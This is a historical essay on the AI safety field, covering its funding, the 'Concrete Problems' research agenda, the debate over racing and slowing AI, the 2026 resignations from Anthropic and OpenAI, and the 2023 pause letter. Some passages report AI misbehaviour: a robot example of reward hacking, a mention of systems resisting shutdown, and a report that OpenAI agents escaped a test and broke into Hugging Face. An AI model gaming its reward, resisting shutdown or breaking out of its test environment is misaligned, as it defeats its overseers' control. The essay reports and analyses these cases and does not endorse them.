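*Activism by the AI Community (2020)* calls the Puerto Rico conference a landmark and lists some of the research groups that followed it. Two new university centres matter most here. In late 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation that funds research in many disciplines, gave £10 million for a Centre for the Future of Intelligence, based in Cambridge. In August 2016 Stuart Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley to study how to make AI systems behave in line with human values. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million, its largest grant in the field at the time, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. FLI and the Leverhulme Trust also contributed.

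*A genealogy of AI safety* gives the fullest account of later spending, using one person's dataset of 323 events up to June 2026. It reports that Open Philanthropy spent $1.19 million on technical safety in 2015, $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017, with a peak of $81.7 million in 2021. The 2017 figure includes a single $30 million grant to OpenAI, but spending doubled that year even without it. In 2019 Open Philanthropy also committed $55 million over five years to a new policy centre at Georgetown University.

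The same dataset adds up individual grants from all funders. The figure for 2020 and 2021 is what remains after subtracting the other periods from the total of $764 million:

| Period | Itemised grants | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2019 | $128 million | $21 million |
| 2020 and 2021 | $59 million | $30 million |
| 2022 and 2023 | $242 million | $121 million |
| 2024 to June 2026 | $335 million | $134 million |

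The figure in the second row must be too low, because Open Philanthropy alone reportedly spent more than that on technical safety in 2021. The compiler also searched recent years more thoroughly than early ones. The table is therefore better evidence of a large increase than of its exact size or timing.

The source of the money changed as well. By this count, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, and Britain's AI Security Institute was the largest new public source, at $159 million. Investors put about another $268 million into safety start-ups. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for alignment research. It later reported that new partners had brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and announced the first 60 grantees. One billionaire who was worried about AI had paid for most of a comparable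 competition in 2015.

A 2025 estimate put the field at about 600 full-time workers in technical safety and 500 in policy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in the same author's figures for 2022. Technical work grew by about 26% a year over that period, and non-technical work by about 71%. MIRI's count for 2014 was five technical workers, which would mean average growth of about 55% a year through 2025, although MIRI counted only people working on alignment, a narrower group.

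### Catastrophe as a machine-learning problem

To work on AI risk, machine-learning researchers needed not only grants but also problems they could study on existing systems, with results that others could compare. MIRI relied more on formal logic and philosophy, which gave most of these researchers little to work with.

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and three colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The six worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of an AI system, and they illustrated five research problems with an imaginary cleaning robot:

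1. Avoiding negative side effects. The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
2. Avoiding reward hacking. Rewarded for seeing no mess, the robot switches off its own vision.
3. Scalable oversight. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone, and nobody has time to check every item.
4. Safe exploration. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
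5. Robustness to distributional shift, meaning a change from the conditions in which the system learned. Habits that were safe in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Amodei and his co-authors acknowledged that most public discussion of accidents had been about extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent machine with a badly specified goal. They did not rule out these scenarios, but thought researchers could discuss accidents productively without them, and that including them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They expected the five problems to matter more as AI became more capable, and hoped practical work would help with both short-term and long-term risks.

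The first problem shows how the translation worked. One of their suggestions was to give the robot a penalty for changing its surroundings:

score = R − λ × d(s, s₀)

Here R is the reward for the task, s is the state of the room, s₀ is the state it is compared with, d measures the difference, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose cleaning the floor carefully earns 10 points, a shortcut through the vase earns 11, and only the broken vase counts as a difference, with d = 1. Without the penalty, the robot takes the shortcut. If λ is 2, the shortcut scores 11 − 2 = 9, so the robot goes around the vase.

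Choosing s₀ is difficult. If s₀ is the room as the robot found it, the robot has a reason to reverse every change, including those that people make. Amodei and his co-authors therefore suggested comparing the room with how it would have been if the robot had stood still. They also proposed an experiment in which a simulated agent has to move a block past vases it hasn't been told to avoid. A graduate student could build that experiment, and others could try to improve on the result.

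The vase has the same role as the anthill in Tegmark's story about the dam. But a penalty that protects simulated vases may not restrain a machine clever enough to find gaps in the definition of d. The list also omits the problem that a capable system may resist being switched off, which the 2015 priorities document had discussed at length. Researchers who worked through all five problems could still have missed what worried Yudkowsky most.

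"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used a cleaning robot as its example and mostly left out the long-term worry, though at least three of its six authors had already dealt with it. Amodei and Steinhardt were GiveWell's main advisers on AI risk, and in 2015 they had recommended research on how systems cope with a change of context. Amodei had also helped Open Philanthropy review the FLI applications, and Paul Christiano led one of the projects that won FLI money.

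One line of this research became so widely used that it stopped being a safety topic. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers as its reward, back to "Concrete Problems" and a 2017 paper by Christiano and others. It roughly counts 25 papers on the method in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time the method was standard industry practice.

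In 2016 the extreme scenarios seemed like an obstacle to precise research, but researchers have since returned to some of them in experiments. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper presented in August 2026, describes how safety experiments make speculative risks from rogue AI tangible, for instance through stress tests and "microcosms".

### How colleagues reacted

FLI took its case to machine-learning conferences. In July 2015 it ran a booth at one of the largest, and in December its members helped organise a symposium at another, NIPS. The symposium followed the Puerto Rico pattern, with panels on near-term effects, when general AI might arrive, and research priorities. Krakovna (2015) reported in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* that LeCun, Ng and Shane Legg of DeepMind took part.

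Ng had become known for comparing worries about general AI to worries about overpopulation on Mars. At the symposium he repeated the comparison with Alpha Centauri in place of Mars, but he also endorsed long-term safety research, saying it wasn't his cup of tea and somebody should do it. His main argument was that nobody can forecast more than five years ahead. The roboticist Murray Shanahan answered that somebody so uncertain can't rule out general AI within 20 years. Legg thought the press exaggerated how near the danger was, but that the research still needed more thought and resources. He recommended work on interrupting AI systems and on containing them, topics closer to the original worry than the examples about mops and vases.

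David Krueger, later a co-author of the 2026 interviews with leading researchers, was starting out in deep learning at the time. He has said he was excited when Russell began to speak about the risk in 2013, and disappointed when the people around him dismissed Russell as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that machine learning had displaced. He also remembers Hinton, Bengio and LeCun playing down the danger, although all three signed the 2015 letter. The campaign had relied on Russell's authority, which counted for much less among the researchers who were about to take over the field. FLI's first grants had also under-represented them. "Concrete Problems", by contrast, came partly from Google's deep-learning team.

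Krueger dates a new period to 2016, when open mockery became less common, and credits the change to that paper and to the first workshop on AI safety at a leading machine-learning conference. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone, they said it was cool and told him about their own research. If he asked whether they were worried, they said not really. He felt that they were humouring him as they might a cult member.

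This is one man's memory of conversations a decade earlier, and he had hoped for alarm, so he may have been quick to hear indifference. But it fits the lack of urgency that Grace and her colleagues found in their 2016 survey. The framing presented safety as a normal research topic, and people treated it as one, which meant that most researchers felt free to ignore it.

### What caused the growth

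Bostrom's book, Musk's warnings and the Puerto Rico conference all came within about a year of one another, while AI was improving quickly. The events of 2016 and 2017 followed all of them, so the timing doesn't show what effect each one had.

At least one donor was interested in AI risk before Bostrom's book appeared. GiveWell lists conversations on the subject with Tallinn and with MIRI's predecessor in 2011, and it interviewed Tom Mitchell, Russell and Dietterich between February and April 2014. MIRI credited the book with supplying the questions that Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman were asking, but called the conference the turning point.

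The timing of the grants is better evidence of what shaped their form than of whether donors would have given at all. Musk announced his gift just after the conference, and Soares wrote that he was impressed by how fast AI researchers were taking up the problem. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in March 2015, two months after its staff had attended. The conference very probably affected when both donors acted. But Musk had compared developing AI to summoning a demon the previous autumn, and he might well have funded research anyway.

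Progress in AI would have increased the number of safety researchers even if nobody had changed their mind. Attendance at NIPS nearly doubled between 2014 and 2015, to almost 4,000, and if a fixed share of researchers cares about safety, the number who care grows with the field. Some topics later grew with very little help from donors. *A genealogy of AI safety* found only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, while the number of papers on its more specialised methods rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. The grant total is probably incomplete, and it excludes research that companies pay for without calling it a grant. Still, large language models would have given researchers a reason to study interpretability even without the Puerto Rico conference.

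It is also hard to credit the framing for individual grants. Russell's centre at Berkeley is the most impressive result, but Open Philanthropy could have funded him without an open letter. He was already eminent and convinced of the risk, and the donor had interviewed him in February 2014. Veloso seems more likely to have been drawn in by a mild invitation, but her project on explaining decisions might have found money elsewhere. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the winners would have done so. The grants most clearly concerned with catastrophe therefore tend to be the ones that least needed the framing, and those that relied on it most may only have relabelled existing research.

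The Leverhulme Trust is better evidence that the framing helped attract funding, because it was a general research foundation, not a donor known for worrying about AI. It funded a centre for the future of intelligence, whose name fit the framing of the open letter.

On this evidence, the framing probably did more to change who could receive money than to persuade donors to give it. Before 2015, donors who worried about AI could support MIRI or Bostrom's institute and not much else. By the summer of 2015, they could choose among about 300 proposals, many from universities. This was a substantial achievement, because even committed donors can do little for a field that has no researchers to hire.

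### The field as a closed community

Critics who studied the same growth reached less favorable conclusions. In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They argue that outsiders need to understand this culture to judge its claims, which were gaining influence over companies and governments.

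*A genealogy of AI safety* says these ideas entered the mainstream in about 2022, seven years after the Puerto Rico conference, partly because of the FTX Future Fund. Sam Bankman-Fried, who owned the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and supported effective altruism, financed this charitable fund. The paper estimates that it gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, and some recipients had to return their grants.

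Shazeda Ahmed said in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that her team began by looking at whom the Future Fund supported. They also interviewed people in the field and studied the careers site 80,000 Hours. The paper examines four places where the community forms and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. The careers site, for example, rates problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and lists jobs in those that score well. A student persuaded by the rating can go straight to a vacancy at an AI company. On the forums, people publish without peer review and quickly build on one another's posts, often unpaid. Ahmed also pointed out that AI safety had attracted recruits because it was neglected, but that it no longer was, given how much money was going into it.

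In the podcast interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), she said that the Future Fund sometimes paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching to do research. The professors regarded this as an ordinary grant, she said, and did not ask about "the ideological project behind this money".

FLI's organisers had also wanted respected academics to take part without having to share FLI's fears. They saw this as a way to get useful research done, whereas Ahmed thought it meant academics were helping a movement whose aims they had not examined. Her complaint is stronger when applied to the whole field than to any one project. A donor's motives do not make a sound result unsound, and professors accept money from many foundations whose philosophy they have never read. But a few like-minded donors can decide which questions get studied, even if every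 project is good.

The study's starting point limits what it can show. Researchers who start with the beneficiaries of an effective altruist's fund are likely to find effective altruism, and could easily miss people like Veloso, who took safety money for ordinary computer science. Ahmed did say that most of her interviewees were earnest and that not all of them were effective altruists. The paper appeared in a special issue whose contributors reviewed one another's work. The editors told Hendrix they arranged this because earlier reviewers had found some of the papers too negative or too sweeping, which the editors saw as pressure not to write about power. They may have been right, but outsiders also criticise AI safety for relying on a circle of sympathetic reviewers.

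The community said little in reply, at least on LessWrong, where a post of the paper's abstract and introduction drew three comments, all about readability, formatting or who had written the paper. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* later made the related point that researchers worried about existential risk had built their own intellectual world, which freed them from academia's faults but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths.

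*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) responds more directly. It accepts the danger of a monoculture but objects that Ahmed and her colleagues set no minimum standard for good research. It proposes a code that would require researchers to share their materials, document how others can verify their claims, and disclose the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Such a code would make it easier for outsiders to find mistakes in papers, but would give them no say in which research the donors fund.

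## Cooperation with AI companies and the avoidance of calls to slow down

AI companies have little reason to oppose safety research, since their customers want products that obey them. Advocates of the mainstream framing asked only for research, so they could treat the companies as allies. DeepMind's three founders sat on the scientific committee of the Puerto Rico conference. By the end of 2015, Russell and Tegmark had assured the industry that they did not want to slow it down.

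Advocates had practical reasons for wanting this alliance. Safety researchers need advanced models to experiment on, and companies own most of them. Companies could also pay for safety teams. And if someone was going to build a dangerous system, advocates wanted the builders to be people who had listened to them for years. Calling for slower progress seemed likely to lose them these benefits. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) quotes Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, who expected that pushing for regulation to slow research would fail and would also lead AI researchers to see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". By Grace's account, the idea of slowing AI down had become almost taboo among the people most worried about extinction.

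### The founding of OpenAI

In December 2015 Musk, Altman and several AI researchers announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory with a billion dollars in pledges. Its founding statement said it was hard to fathom how much good human-level AI could do, and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do "if built or used incorrectly". In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander recalled a headline about a new company "To Make Sure Artificial Intelligence Doesn't Destroy The World".

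OpenAI's founders had close ties to the movement. Musk, FLI's first big donor, and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, had both attended the Puerto Rico conference, and Altman spoke at the Asilomar conference a year after OpenAI launched.

Altman seems to have been influenced more by blunt writing than by mild letters, so it would still be too strong to call OpenAI a product of the mainstream framing. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* traces his decision to found the company to the "doomer" canon. Fear of AI evidently didn't deter either Altman or Musk from building it. In a May 2015 email, later made public in a lawsuit, Altman told Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first.

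The framing removed an obstacle to starting a competitor to DeepMind. Its advocates had denied wanting to slow AI down, so they had no agreed reason to object when people who shared their worries founded one.

Yudkowsky later said that OpenAI's launch had destroyed an emerging spirit of cooperation. He said people had begun to treat the danger as a common problem, and Musk turned it into a contest over who would own the technology. Alexander agreed at least about the contest, writing that OpenAI's creation "probably started a race (against DeepMind)". The lost cooperation is harder to document. There is no sign that the guests in Puerto Rico agreed on who would build advanced AI or how fast, so OpenAI's founders broke no known promise. But they made such an agreement harder to reach by adding a serious competitor that would also have to consent.

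In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

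This influence was hard to keep. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, and Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than thirty times the grant. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, pressure from employees and investors brought him back within five days. The directors had complained about his candour rather than danger from AI, so the episode was an imperfect test of what a safety-minded board can do. Still, it gave people who had counted on a board seat to restrain the company reason to reconsider.

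By then, some of OpenAI's safety researchers had left to found Anthropic, which they presented as even more safety-conscious. Alexander noted that most of Anthropic's $580 million funding round in 2022 came from effective altruists and from rationalists, the community around LessWrong. Its early investors included Jaan Tallinn, who had helped pay for the Puerto Rico conference, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy.

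After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some people in the movement blamed themselves. A commenter on *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, a forum thread by Akash, wrote that the leaders of the dreaded race were all "AI Safety companies" and that ChatGPT had drawn billions into making AI more capable. The commenter concluded, "Counterfactuals and uncertainties aside", that the safety community had created the race. But the counterfactuals matter, because Google was already investing heavily and somebody else might have built a popular chatbot a year or two later. A safer claim is that people worried about AI risk supplied much of the early money and talent for two of the leading competitors, and that framing AI risk as uncontroversial gave them no reason to hesitate.

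### Alexander's case for the alliance

In his August 2022 post "Why Not Slow AI Progress?", Alexander asked readers to imagine a single "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon worked on "fossil fuel capabilities" and Greenpeace on "fossil fuel safety". Everyone would go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He wrote that AI was like this, with two of the biggest safety teams inside DeepMind and OpenAI. Since many safety researchers thought the best hope was to delay superintelligence until somebody knew how to control it, he asked why they didn't at least "glare a little" at friends who worked on making AI more powerful.

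Alexander's main answer was that shame would hurt the wrong companies. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were the most capable of feeling it. If they slowed down, the lead would pass to firms such as Facebook, whose head had called warnings about existential risk irresponsible. Alexander asked whether people would prefer OpenAI to get superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to get it in 2044. He said a law could restrain both, but then China might get it in 2048.

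Whether shaming a careful company into stopping reduces the risk depends on how long the delay is. Suppose a careful company finishing in 2040 would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one 40%, and each further year of safety research removes 5% of the remaining risk. If a shaming campaign stops the careful company and the careless one finishes in 2044, the risk is 40% × 0.95⁴, or about 33%, which is higher than the original 30%. With a six-year delay the risk is about 29%, and with a thirty-year delay it is under 9%. Alexander said that he made up his dates and that the real choice might be between 2030 and 2060.

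Alexander also described what the movement could lose by turning against the companies. He thought their safety teams did good work, with good funding and access to the latest models. Most AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety, but they might come to see its advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. One team was trying to get the companies to agree on a common policy for publishing dangerous results, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had talked about pausing as superintelligence approached. Given these potential losses, Alexander found the argument for "betraying" the companies "pretty slim".

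He did not reject slowing down in principle. He could imagine a rule allowing only three big companies to research human-level AI, and only very slowly. That would be regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit. As a "sort-of-libertarian" he hated the idea, but he would accept it if nothing else worked. He also admitted that reaching an agreement with China might be no harder than solving the technical problem of controlling superintelligence. When he asked AI policy specialists what the plan was, they told him that somebody else was working on it, or that it might be a secret.

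*The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply from Grace's research group, AI Impacts, offered a simpler explanation for the friendship between safety researchers and company researchers. Both wanted a technological utopia and saw AI as the best tool for building it, whereas environmentalists and oil companies share no such goal. Grace suspected that some people disliked delay because it might mean dying just before the utopia arrived.

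### Grace's reply on races

In December 2022 Katja Grace replied at length to Alexander and several others. She complained of a double standard among people who had spent fifteen years trying to design a godlike, perfectly good machine, yet dismissed slowing AI down as unrealistic because it would involve coordinating a lot of people.

Her most technical argument concerned arms races. In an ordinary one, each of two players decides whether to build weapons at a cost of one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. Building is always the better choice, although both players would be better off if neither did it. But AI that might kill everyone changes the payoffs. Grace considered a "suicide race", in which any building destroys everything, and a mixed game, in which it does so half the time. The payoffs to one player are:

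| | Neither builds | You build alone | Rival builds alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| 50% chance of destruction | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

In the suicide race, no player should ever build. In the mixed game, each player should do whatever its rival does, so two players who trust each other can both hold back with no temptation to cheat.

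Whether this argument holds depends on the chance of destruction, p. If your rival holds back, building is worth 9 − 20p, so it is better than holding back only when p is below 45%. If your rival builds, you lose ten units by holding back and 1 + 10p by building, so building is better whenever p is below 90%. Grace's example of 50% is just inside the range where mutual restraint is stable. At 5%, the median from her own surveys, building is better whatever your rival does, as in an ordinary arms race.

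Those figures treat extinction as no worse than losing everything to a rival, and Grace acknowledged making them up. If extinction means losing 1,000 units instead of ten, a player whose rival holds back should build only when p is below about 0.9%, so restraint is stable even for someone who puts the risk at 5%. But the other threshold stays at 90%. A player whose rival is already building should still join, because in this game a second builder adds no danger. Grace's model therefore gives a good reason not to start a race but a much weaker one for leaving a race that has begun, and several companies were already building when she published it.

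Grace had an answer to this too. In a more complicated model, each player divides effort between safety and capabilities, and half of one player's safety work also helps the other. In her example, AI without safety work has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival spends everything on capabilities. The best choice is still to spend everything on safety and let the rival win, because a rival's victory with half the safety work done is better than your own with none. This depends on the rival using the research, as a friend objected in a conversation she recounts. She thought the models "probably aren't very good" and claimed only that nobody should take the case for racing as obvious, which is right. The example is also awkward for Anthropic, because it favours a laboratory that publishes safety research and doesn't compete.

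### Restraint and "defection"

Grace listed valuable technologies that societies had held back, among them nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning and recombinant DNA, which was under a moratorium in the 1970s. Many people had assumed that such restraint would be unheard of. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, she wrote, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures had avoided human cloning with no treaty between them. She wrote that coordination could come from shared information or social disapproval and didn't require anything like a world government.

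The list shows that restraint has precedents, but it is weaker evidence that restraint would work for AI. Vaccine regulators could refuse permission, and no rival country gained a decisive advantage when they did. Several of the technologies were also new when people turned against them, so few businesses depended on them yet. AI was closer to that position in 2015 than it has been since. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that by September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. If Grace was right that restraint is possible, the movement had ruled it out during the years when it would have been least disruptive.

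Grace also objected to the word "defection", which game theorists use for breaking ranks with a partner, because it implies that the safety community owed the companies its silence. She pointed out that AI researchers presumably don't want to destroy the world, so a push for caution also serves their interests, and that they have no moral right to endanger everyone else. It made no sense to her to call it cooperation when the safety community hid what it wanted and the companies built dangerous machines. She thought people who feared the companies' reaction should say "we might get punished" instead of "we shouldn't defect".

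She was right about the word, but removing the moral charge does not remove the fear of punishment, which was the basis for most of Alexander's case. A safety team that loses access to models is worse off regardless of who was right. Grace answered that the community could leave the campaign to outsiders, since plenty of other people have a stake. This seems optimistic, because a company under attack may not distinguish carefully between its critics.

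Alexander doubted that he and Grace disagreed much. After she criticised his post *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* in an interview, he commented that he was not sure she was "actually contra me", a remark preserved on a wiki page about the post. Both thought that slowing AI might be a good idea if it could be done everywhere, but they disagreed about whether to say so while it looked difficult. I think later events supported Grace's position, because the companies did not end the relationship when prominent people began to demand a pause in 2023, and by September 2026 some of the companies' own leaders were calling for a slowdown.

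### The resignations of 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. In seven posts on X, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, and that they therefore had to get there first. This was also Alexander's argument for protecting the careful companies.

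Coxon also wrote that people within the industry used the mainstream framing. Many executives and senior researchers, he said, "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but expressed fear in private. Russell had made a similar remark about senior academics in 2014. This time, colleagues supported the claim under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan reported.

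Coxon told *The Wall Street Journal* that the companies' safety work was sincere, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners (Antonin, 2026, *Good people refuse to do bad things*). He had left two months before his shares vested, so he had little financial reason to exaggerate. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, responded that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*), and published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, called the situation a trap in which everyone believes in the risk and nobody believes they can stop alone.

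David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in early October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, summarised the essay he wrote for *The Atlantic*. Robinson thought OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, but that this no longer worked for such capable systems. That summer, its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

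### Leaving or staying

In an open letter on 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio told safety-minded employees to quit. He addressed it to the researchers he trained and those who trained on his work. He argued that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing the race enough, partly because they sometimes conflicted with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the claim that America must beat China, and each company's claim that it alone would use the technology morally, because none of them was ready to build it safely.

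Bengio was also writing about himself. He had been among the first to sign FLI's letter in 2015, but he now recalled that "motivated reasoning" had led him to minimise his colleagues' warnings for a long time, until ChatGPT appeared. Evidently he had been able to sign the letter while thinking the danger remote. He also stood to gain from his advice, because he was recruiting for LawZero, his non-profit laboratory in Montreal, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

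He granted that employees who stay have far more information and resources than the public. Other arguments for staying resemble Alexander's. *Two Anthropics*, a commentator's essay, summarises the company's case: a careful frontier laboratory can hire the best alignment researchers, get policymakers to listen and set practices that rivals copy. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. Critics of such moves reply that slowing AI means restraining these companies, which will resist, and that Anthropic already employs so many of the field's talented people that they may come to think alike.

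The evidence on how much insiders can achieve is mixed. In the week Robinson left, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new model that had failed its safety tests, the kind of decision advocates had hoped safety teams would make possible. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that no laboratory could responsibly keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". But Nolan reported that OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model in late August. Anthropic had also removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). Alexander had hoped that friendly companies would slow down when superintelligence was near, and that pledge was about as close as any of them had come to promising to do so.

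Joe Benton took a position between the two. He left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that politicians would not restrain a technology whose most advanced systems they could not see, since a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He added that even willing companies would risk prosecution or lawsuits under antitrust law if they agreed among themselves to hold back.

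Bengio's advice suits some employees better than others. When a pretraining researcher like Coxon leaves, the company loses someone who was making its models more powerful. When a safety researcher leaves, the company may release its models just as soon and with less testing, unless the departure alarms enough people to change the company's course. Coxon's departure attracted enormous attention, and *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public concern about AI risk in the days that followed. The surge drew much of its force from Hubinger and Marks, who confirmed what Coxon said and kept their jobs.

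## The open letters and summit of 2023

Before 2023, the main open letters about AI risk had called for research or for agreement on broad principles. In spring 2023, two organisations departed from this approach in different ways. FLI asked for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, which would have been expensive, but avoided the word "extinction". Two months later the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that mentioned extinction but called for no particular action. By November the governments of 28 countries had signed a declaration on the dangers of advanced AI.

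### The pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available to the public, on 14 March 2023. FLI dated its letter eight days later. By 29 March, when Fortune (2023) reported on the letter, more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Musk, Bengio, Russell and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

FLI called on every AI laboratory in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols that made new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard of proof for criminal convictions, and because nobody in 2023 knew how to meet it for a large language model, the request, taken literally,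 could have meant a pause of many years.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) kept much of the mainstream framing in its open letter. It relied on eminent names, gave no risk estimate, and asked about propaganda and lost jobs before it asked about nonhuman minds that might "obsolete and replace us". It also denied wanting to stop AI development in general, and *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) repeated the denial. OpenAI had recently written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and FLI answered, "That point is now." But Russell and Tegmark, who had assured the industry in 2015 that they did not want to slow AI research down, were now asking for exactly that, at least for the largest models.

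The central request was also badly defined. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objected that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The obvious measure was the computing power used in training, but OpenAI had not disclosed this for GPT-4.

According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the early signatures included fake ones for Yann LeCun and Xi Jinping, and FLI then began to verify each new signer.

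No laboratory announced a pause. By July, Musk himself had launched a new AI company, xAI. That month, Fortune (2023) reported on a rival letter from BCS, Britain's chartered institute for computing. BCS called the proposed pause unrealistic and said it played into the hands of bad actors.

### What Tegmark said the letter was for

Six months later, Tegmark told MIT Technology Review that the "key goal" had been "to mainstream the conversation". In Semafor, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) similarly quotes him as saying that his key goal was "to legitimize this", so that people would feel safe discussing whether to slow down. Tegmark thought many people were anxious but kept quiet for fear of "being branded Luddite scaremongers". He added, "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause."

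Tegmark put more weight on the pause itself in his interview with *The Guardian*. The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"* reports that he again considered the letter a success because the dangers had won mainstream acceptance. But he also insisted that companies stop making models more powerful until they could meet agreed safety standards, and said that agreeing on the standards "will naturally cause the pause". The three interviews are compatible, since Tegmark wanted a pause, didn't think a letter would bring one about, and hoped the discussion would lead to rules that would.

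Tegmark gave all three interviews when the six months were up, and a campaigner whose main demand has just failed has an obvious reason to say he wanted something else. But he had already described the purpose of the Puerto Rico conference as "mainstreaming." Two researchers also questioned early signers within weeks of the letter's release and found that they hadn't expected a pause either.

The letter did well if its aim was to start a discussion. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) concluded that it had "helped normalize expressing deep AI fears". The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) went further, claiming that the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". That is too generous, because millions of people had already tried ChatGPT and the release of GPT-4 would have caused an argument without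 any letter.

Asking for a pause may also have made smaller requests look moderate. In May a Senate subcommittee heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter. Commonweal reported that both wanted vigorous regulation. Altman resisted a moratorium on development, while Marcus proposed one only on releasing new systems to the public. A year earlier, it would have seemed remarkable for the head of a leading AI company to ask senators to regulate it, but compared with a six-month halt, the request sounded like a compromise. One hearing can't show that the letter caused this, since Altman had his own reasons to support regulation.

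### Why the early signers signed

The worked example about undemanding requests suggests that a pause letter should reveal more about its signers' beliefs than the 2015 letter did. Under the example's invented figures, a pause made sense only to people who put the risk above 5%. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) examined what some of the signers believed.

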